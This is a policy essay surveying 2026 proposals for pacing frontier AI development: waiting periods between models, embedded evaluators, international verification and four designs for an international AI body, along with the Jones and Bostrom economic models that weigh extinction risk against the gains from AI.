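It is also the hardest because no higher authority can enforce it. A US court can fine a company that breaks its word, and an evaluator can report the company, but neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's evaluators work in its best laboratory. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools could let both countries slow down without trusting each other, as verification did in nuclear arms control. However, the signatories of the July letter were asking for such tools because the tools were not ready. Amodei also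 wants the United States to keep its lead and its controls on chip exports, which gives China a reason to hesitate.

The Toda Peace Institute objects to limiting governance to a single coalition of democracies. If the risks are as large as Amodei says, it argues, the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should lie with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification. This would include China from the start, but it would also include many governments with no frontier AI to slow down, and it could take longer than a deal among a handful of companies.

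### A wait before the next model

On 30 November Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) contains five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
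- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future models.
- Developers could not go past certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period, the most original of these measures, would slow the feedback loop in automated AI research. Companies would have to wait two or three months before using each new model in their research, which would give people time to test the model before it influences its successor. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

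A post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows how such a rule might work. The testing period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor can release one version early, for example to help stop a model that is already causing damage. The hash prevents a developer from testing one model and then using another. It does not show whether someone at the company has secretly used the model for other work, which is one reason to have evaluators on site.

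Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. The first reason is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a halt that China had also accepted and that others could verify. Amodei's case against MIRI's proposal therefore has to rely mainly on his view that a halt is infeasible.

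### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

IFP has a more cautious proposal. It thinks the evidence justifies preparation but not yet a slowdown. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research or new applications of existing models. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

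IFP recommends 23 measures to prepare for this, chosen to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. The office would work with industry to develop verification technology and build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. The United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. National AI institutes would work on the same problems, and those in Europe and Japan already belong to the testing network.

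Most of this work may appeal to governments because they could start it without settling how dangerous AI is. Verification tools take time to build, and a president who decided in a crisis to seek a deal with China would need them immediately. But several of IFP's other measures would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead. IFP regards that lead as a source of time and leverage, but China may well see it as the purpose of the whole plan.

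An option is useful only if someone uses it in time. If capabilities are growing exponentially, a threshold that looks distant could be months away, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide. The companies affected would also have a strong incentive to argue that they had not crossed it.

### Is the delay long enough?

Critics who want a longer slowdown have estimated how much the November proposals would delay AI progress. They use a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

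| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because a company can carry on its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. For Anthropic's six-week training delay, Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later, though he thinks this is somewhat too low. All these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but the estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. His best reply is that 60 to 90 days is a starting point, and that the power to block dangerous models could cause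 much longer delays. That depends on whether an agency that does not yet exist would be willing to use this power against some of the country's most valuable companies.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the approach altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver needs to stop, but Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that driving on teaches the driver nothing about where it is, and Amodei would dispute both assumptions. Yet his own argument that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" makes stopping look more reasonable than he allows. If he is right, researchers could study those models for quite some time before they needed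 stronger ones.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. On this view, Amodei's third step matters most, and the first two are useful mainly as preparation for it.

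### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. They worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests. Amodei runs a company that would have to follow the rules he suggests, as would its competitors, and that recently sold shares to the public.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that every one of the September proposals benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time and wanted the government to make its competitors do the kind of testing it already did. Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government backs them and can impose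 heavy fines. Evaluators paid by AI companies might go easy on them, and evaluators earning a fraction of an AI engineer's salary might soon apply for a job at the company they were checking. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

The November essay partly meets these objections. Evaluators would be compulsory, and the government could itself block models. Amodei also says, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking legal protection would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also place the greatest burden on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.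 But a legal duty to admit evaluators doesn't settle who pays them or where they work next, and large companies can bear the cost of audits and tests more easily than small ones.

The dispute over antitrust is harder to resolve. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman has said that OpenAI can work on safety without one, and he is probably right about evaluators and testing. But with a joint limit on speed, a few dominant companies would be agreeing to compete less, and customers and smaller rivals would have good reason to be suspicious even if the motive was safety. Governments could avoid this problem by setting the limit themselves. They would have to do so in any agreement with China, since Anthropic and OpenAI cannot sign a treaty.

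## The case for a permanent international body, and four designs for one

If governments agreed on a limit, someone would have to run the agreement year to year. Many researchers think this requires a permanent institution, because AI changes faster than diplomats can renegotiate a treaty.

A permanent body could help keep compute thresholds up to date. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that states license any model that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but they expected the number to change as algorithms improved. Choosing a new number requires knowing how efficient the best algorithms have become. A permanent technical staff could track that, while delegates to an annual conference would have to rely on what the companies told them.

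A permanent body could also issue warnings that rivals believe. If Washington announced that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, Beijing might well dismiss it as propaganda. A warning would be harder to dismiss if it came from an organisation that China helped fund and staff. Governments would first have to agree on what to report. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

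A permanent body can also settle disputes and apply the same answer when a question comes up again. Two governments can disagree in good faith about, for example, whether further training of an old model counts as training a new one. Without such a body, each disagreement goes back to ministers, who may be tempted to give way on it in exchange for concessions on tariffs.

Trager and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air safety standards. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year the agency was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Much of the improvement came from better aircraft. Aviation safety was also an easier problem than AI, because no government expected unsafe airliners to give it a military advantage.

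### The institutions that researchers proposed in 2023

Much of this debate goes back to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven co-authors included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They described four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, like the IPCC.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check compliance.
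- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for safety research.

Only the Commission has a close counterpart today, the UN's scientific panel, which began its three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Ho and colleagues had worried that governments would politicise a commission with broad political representation, and thought a less formal panel of scientists might do better. The UN partly followed that approach by appointing experts in a personal capacity.

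Of the four designs, governments have so far built the one that demands the least of them. The other three exist only in fragments, such as the AI safety institutes' joint tests and WAICO's promise to provide technology to developing countries. Chatham House has noted that no single global institution researches safer AI.

### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor how states regulate frontier AI. A second agreement, borrowing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar any state without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips, so states would join largely to get them.

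If the agency copied the IAEA's constitution, almost any state could join. A board of 35 states, with seats reserved for those most advanced in AI, would make most decisions by simple majority. What each member paid would depend mainly on its national income. The agency would not build AI, so it would have no models or profits to share.

Inspectors could reduce existential risk by finding a dangerous training run in time to stop it, or by deterring developers who fear being discovered. But Trager and colleagues see several problems with the nuclear model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for AI would cover the United States and China, which develop most frontier AI. The nuclear powers also share an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb, whereas each leading AI power has reason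 to hope that inspectors will bring home the other's secrets.

### A body that certifies states

Trager and colleagues try to avoid this problem by keeping foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. Their International AI Organization would certify governments rather than companies. To be certified, a state would have to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The state's own regulator would oversee the companies, and the international body would judge whether that regulator was effective.

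Trade restrictions would give states a reason to get certified. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. In the stricter version of the plan, a state must write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. This helps because governments are usually reluctant to punish a cheat, and each hopes another will do it. Under this arrangement, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

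Any state could seek a certificate, though a small group might start the scheme. Trager and colleagues leave the voting rule open. They suggest a board with seats for states at the frontier, other states, technical experts and civil society, and they are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN. States would pay for their own regulators, and a state that could not afford one could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. The organisation, or a separate one, would also help spread safe AI technology.

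Certification would reduce existential risk mainly by removing the incentive for lax regulation. A developer could not escape the rules by moving abroad, and governments would have less reason to fear losing the market to a rival by setting strict rules. However, the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the military and keep its certificate.

### A joint laboratory

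The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). People have since used the name for very different plans.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the most drastic. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do almost all economically useful work. In Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a limit of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would block larger runs by anyone else, member states would verify one another's compliance, and states that broke the rules would lose access to AI chips. (Miotti later founded ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*.)

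The laboratory would start with models about as capable as those that existed in 2023 and try to build safer versions. It would make more capable ones only if it could prove these safe. In *Taking control* (2023), another account of the plan, world leaders and AI experts would decide when further development is safe. If the ban outside held, the laboratory could take as long as it needed, which is the main way it would reduce existential risk. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence yet that the safer kinds of AI they hope for can work.

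All states could join, jointly support the laboratory and share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. Access to the research would be much more restricted. Scientists would work in isolated groups under strict secrecy, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but it doesn't account for the Soviet spies who worked on the project.

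Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and set political feasibility aside. One option is CERN's own rule, which gives each member country one vote. CERN runs on public money alone, and each member sends a scientific and a political delegate to its council, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* explains. But this model may not suit AI, because CERN publishes its results and few governments worry about who finds a new particle first.

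Other versions are milder. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has long hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approaches. At Davos in January 2026 he said he thought he would support a pause if all the other companies were willing, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, has little in common with MAGIC except the name. It proposes a European laboratory, with some private money and room for like-minded partners, largely to make Europe competitive.

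### A jointly owned enterprise

The fourth design, from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), is based on the satellite organization Intelsat. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to jointly own a global communications network. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the technology.

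Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it began with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of those decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

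Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops this into a detailed plan for "Intelsat for AGI". The enterprise's nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would buy shares, receive profits in proportion and be able to buy advanced chips, but they could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the enterprise's approval. Non-member countries that also kept to this limit would be in "good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the enterprise's models and a part of the 10% of shares set aside for them.

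The enterprise would hire one or more companies to build AGI and later superintelligence. Existential risk would fall because a developer with no close rival could stop for months when something looked dangerous without losing its lead. This depends on the enterprise choosing to stop, since the plan doesn't require it to wait until alignment is solved.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them, with 23% for sale to later members and companies. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and, under the main proposal, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty attached to the proposal drops the founders' consent, which could let the United States take even major decisions alone. Companies could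 own shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds.

With the founders' consent restored, any four of the nine could block a major decision, so the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan could block one if all four acted together.

### An undeclared data centre

Suppose the body learns from satellite images and electricity records that a member state has a large undeclared data centre. The chips inside could train a model far above the agreed limit.

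| Design | Who investigates | Who votes | Who can veto | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | The agency's inspectors, if the state lets them in | The board, by majority, then the UN Security Council | Nobody on the board; the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK on the Council | Loss of chip imports; perhaps UN sanctions |
| Certification body | The state's own regulator, whose work the body then reviews | The governing board | Not settled | Loss of the certificate, then trade bans under members' own laws |
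| Joint laboratory | Other member states | Not settled in MAGIC; one vote per state under CERN's rule | Nobody under CERN's rule | A ban on selling the state AI chips |
| Jointly owned enterprise | Overseers from the enterprise | Member states, by shares; founders also by head in the main proposal | The United States; also any four founders in the main proposal | Penalties for the member; an outsider could lose its good standing and its AI trade |

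If the data centre is in Japan, all four designs could probably deal with it. Japan has no permanent seat on the Security Council, trade bans would hurt it badly, and in the enterprise it would need three other founders to protect it.

Even if China vetoed UN sanctions, the inspectorate's board could still publish a finding, and other states could then withhold chips on their own. Certification would put more pressure on China because the trade bans need no Security Council vote, although China has already lost access to many of the best chips and so has less to fear from losing the rest. In the enterprise, China could not block a decision alone even if it bought all 23% of the shares on sale.

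The hardest case is a secret American data centre. The United States could veto action in the Security Council, and its 52% share would let it block any major decision against it in the enterprise. Forethought wants leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the enterprise's data centres to guard against this sort of betrayal, but a secret data centre would not have one. The allies' real leverage would be their ability to stop selling chipmaking machines. A certification body could in theory withdraw America's certificate, but other members would then have to shut out AI products on which many of their own companies depend. Trager and colleagues recognise that losing one key market could lead other members to leave in turn.

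### If all four had a veto

Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to join a body that could outvote them on a matter of survival. The obvious solution is to give the United States, China, Europe and Japan a veto each. But in the case of the data centre, none of the four could then be punished without its own consent, and each could also block penalties against friendly countries. The inspectorate would lose its majority vote, the certification body its automatic penalties, and the enterprise the American control that was supposed to attract Washington.

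Giving Europe a veto would require either separate vetoes for the UK and the EU or a standing agreement between them on a shared one. The EU normally decides foreign policy by unanimity, so any one of its 27 governments might be able to hold up the body's decisions.

Whether a veto is safe depends on the decision it covers. If all four must approve a larger training run at a joint laboratory, a deadlock stops the run, which is the cautious outcome. But a deadlock over whether to approve an inspection protects the suspect. A veto over rule changes is also dangerous, though more slowly, because it could keep an outdated compute threshold in place.

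A sensible compromise would therefore give the four powers a veto over permission to build, but not over inspections or the publication of findings. For penalties, the body could follow the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. But the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking the appointment of new judges, so the four powers would also have to give up any veto over staff appointments.

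### Power, delay and capture

An organisation with the only frontier AI in the world would be extraordinarily powerful, as would anyone who seized it. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to use them. However, half of the computers would still be in the United States, within reach of American soldiers. Forethought also argues that the likely alternative is control by a single country, which is a fair reply if someone is going to build superintelligence soon anyway, but a poor one if a halt is possible. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests leaving development to companies and letting investors worldwide own shares in them. This would spread the profits widely, but a small shareholder in another country would have little say in an emergency. Inspection and certification bodies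 would avoid most of the problem of concentrated power because they wouldn't build AI.

International bodies are also slow. Ho and colleagues concede that standard-setting takes time and suggest starting with a small group when a risk is urgent. Intelsat began with a small group, which signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law that started the process, and left the hardest questions for later. That is quick for a treaty, but AI companies now release several generations of models in two years.

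A joint project might speed up the race. Forethought wants the enterprise to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that AGI would arrive earlier. In exchange, the developers would have a bigger lead and more freedom to pause, but the plan could go badly wrong if China responded by racing harder. The European plans carry a similar risk on a smaller scale, since Pataki and Reddel, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, call this perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. MAGIC would avoid the problem only if its ban on everyone else's frontier projects came first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* similarly points out that governments reached a political agreement on protecting the ozone layer before they worked out detailed controls. It argues for an inspectorate instead.

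One bloc could also capture the body. Intelsat was a Cold War project, and Washington kept the UN out of the negotiations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The nine founders of the AGI version would be the United States and its allies, and Forethought admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought would make the first treaty temporary, as Intelsat's was. Intelsat's members capped the American share of votes at 40% when they renegotiated. Members of the AGI body would renegotiate within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might control most of the world's superintelligence and have little reason to give up votes.

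### Proposals at the UN in September 2026

The newest proposals came on 22 September 2026, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The plan also includes shared incident reporting, and the new body might have UN backing (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not take part (The Hague Insider, 2026, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*).

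Without the United States and China, the body could not inspect most frontier developers. It could still start something like the certification scheme, which Trager and colleagues thought a small group might launch and others might join later. Its members would have some leverage, because American and Chinese companies want to sell in Europe and the Netherlands controls the export of ASML's machines. But the 21 governments might not be willing to shut out the best AI products to enforce a safety standard.

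Other leaders wanted something broader. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The hub sounds much like the Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described in 2023. Pakistan supported pacing but warned that it must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A body that asks poorer countries to forgo frontier AI will probably have to offer them a share of the benefits, as MAGIC and Forethought's plan both do.

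The American response was discouraging for all four designs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

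## The case for continuing without a stop

If Washington keeps to that position, non-stop development will continue by default. Some people also defend it as the best policy.

A government that chose to continue without a stop could add no new limits and rely on the companies, their customers and the courts. Or it could let AI capability rise while it tested models before release and strengthened hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers against misuse. Testing overlaps with pacing, since an agency that tests a model may hold it back for a few weeks. Supporters of continuing and supporters of pacing can therefore disagree less than it seems. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed the July letter, said most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

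Whether it is wise to develop AI without a stop is a separate question from whether anyone can keep doing it. Developers might be able to continue for years even if doing so is a mistake. They might also have to stop for lack of chips or money, even if continuing would be wise.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Stopping would cost people income, and perhaps years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model to compare those losses with the danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g each year but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it, and then lives for good at the level of consumption it has reached. Expected wellbeing is the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors:

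e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today and u is the wellbeing that people get from consumption.

To weigh growth against lives, Jones expresses the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. Typical American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. Society should keep running the AI as long as the yearly extinction risk, δ, multiplied by v is less than the growth rate, g. With an extinction risk of 1% a year and growth of 10%, the expected loss is about 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the AI is worth running.

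The balance shifts as people get richer, because they have more to lose. Under log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v rises by g every year. It starts at 6, and society should stop when it reaches g/δ, which is 10. Jones's equations then reduce to:

T = 1/δ − v/g

With these numbers, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over those 40 years would be about one in three. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never start.

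A small increase in annual risk changes the best choice from 40 years to none, and at about 1.7% it is already best not to start. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that precisely, and Jones calls the values of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

How long society should run the AI depends heavily on risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. Log utility corresponds to a γ of 1. At higher values, the benefit of extra income shrinks rapidly, and wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of money can exceed. If γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum, and society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the figures are 2.4 years and 2%.

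Jones also considers a single decision between using AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and doing without it, with growth continuing at 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, lives of 100 years | 10% growth, lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption, lives of 100 years | Infinite consumption, lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
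| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, doubling the length of life changes the answer greatly, but unlimited wealth hardly changes it. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so their value isn't capped the way the value of extra wealth is.

Thirty-eight percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who puts it at exactly 10% and has a γ of 2 should reject an AI that only makes people rich but accept one that also doubles their lifespans. The economic case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. AI would have to halve death rates, which is more demanding than discovering some useful drugs.

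Concern for future generations can justify accepting either less risk or more, depending on whether people live longer. When Jones gives the future more weight, with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit too.

Many people would reject some of this arithmetic. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although extinction would also prevent everything people might do afterwards. The model also leaves out safety research that could reduce the risk before anyone ran the AI. This omission is the most serious for policy, since even MIRI wants a halt that ends eventually. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow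 for pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a temporary pause is best in some cases.

### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the danger to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the effects of delaying superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

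Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice was to launch now or never, people alive today would gain years on average unless the risk of extinction was above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI raised the average time people have left from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the threshold at 33%.

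If the date can be chosen, the best one depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the extra research saves more people, on average, than die that year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a best delay of about three years, when the risk would be about 10%. The best delay would be shorter if safety progress were very fast, because researchers would soon finish the work, or very slow, because waiting would achieve so little.

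The formula makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom turns the average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that lower rate, the best delay in the same example is roughly eight years, and the risk at launch is about 3%. The true best delay would be a little shorter, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it would still be far longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests between models.

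Bostrom then adds discounting of the future, better quality of life and aversion to risk. Most of the resulting delays are still only months or a few years. The timing of a pause matters more than its length, because researchers would probably learn fastest once they had the actual system to study. Bostrom would therefore move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up now to reach that stage sooner.

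This argument counts only the interests of people already alive. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom accepted that this view may be only one part of a more plausible ethics. A reader who gives much weight to future generations has a strong reason to wait longer. Häggström is 58 and so closer than most people to the deaths that Bostrom wants to prevent, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

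Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do, and Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards. If four rich or powerful members of a coordination body set the pace of AI development for everyone, they might well choose a slower one than poorer countries would.

Bostrom's late pause would still need cooperation. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when AGI was near, neither could safely stop alone. He suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. Governments would have to prepare that arrangement while development continued at full speed.

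### How a pause could backfire

Supporters of non-stop development also argue that a pause could leave the world in more danger than before. The most influential version of this argument in Washington is that the United States could lose its lead over China, since the Trump administration has made American dominance in AI a national goal. Like Amodei's objection to a pause, this is a much stronger argument against one country stopping alone than against an agreed halt.

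Bostrom warns that a moratorium with an exemption for national security would push AI development out of civilian companies and into the military, where fewer outsiders could see it and developers might be less competent at alignment.

The end of a pause could be dangerous as well. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for three years but let research on algorithms continue. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, each chip could then do the work of 27 today. If the stock of chips had also doubled every year, the first training run after the pause could use effectively more than 200 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Developers might make that increase in a single step, whereas they would normally make it over several models and could learn from the failures of each.

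That calculation probably exaggerates the jump, since researchers need large experiments to find out which new algorithms work. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid most of the jump by also restricting algorithm research and chip production. But those restrictions require more surveillance of laboratories and factories, which strengthens another objection, that a halt gives power to whoever enforces it.

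Bostrom fears that a tightly enforced global ban could gradually lead to some form of totalitarianism. It could also become permanent by accident, because no country could continue development and show that the ban was unnecessary. A commentary from the National University of Singapore makes a related complaint about Anthropic's support for a pause, asking what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume. MIRI lists some conditions, but none comes with a test that an official could apply.

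Continuing would concentrate power too. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss how those two companies could outbid everyone else for computing power within a few years. Neither could name any force strong enough to counter the trend. The choice may therefore be between giving power to an international inspectorate, which would at least not own a superintelligence, and leaving it with two American companies and the government that regulates them.

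Some opponents of a pause think it will never happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic later delayed training, and although the delay was small, it makes his prediction look too confident.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would also continue development, but they don't expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt new technology and reorganise around it.

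Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. Asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks, collect reports of failures, and avoid restrictions whose only justification is a belief that reasonable people can reject.

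They argue mainly against nonproliferation, their name for any policy that limits who can have powerful AI, from chip export controls to licences for developers. They think it would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost, already small for a government, falls every year as algorithms improve. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive as the cost fell.

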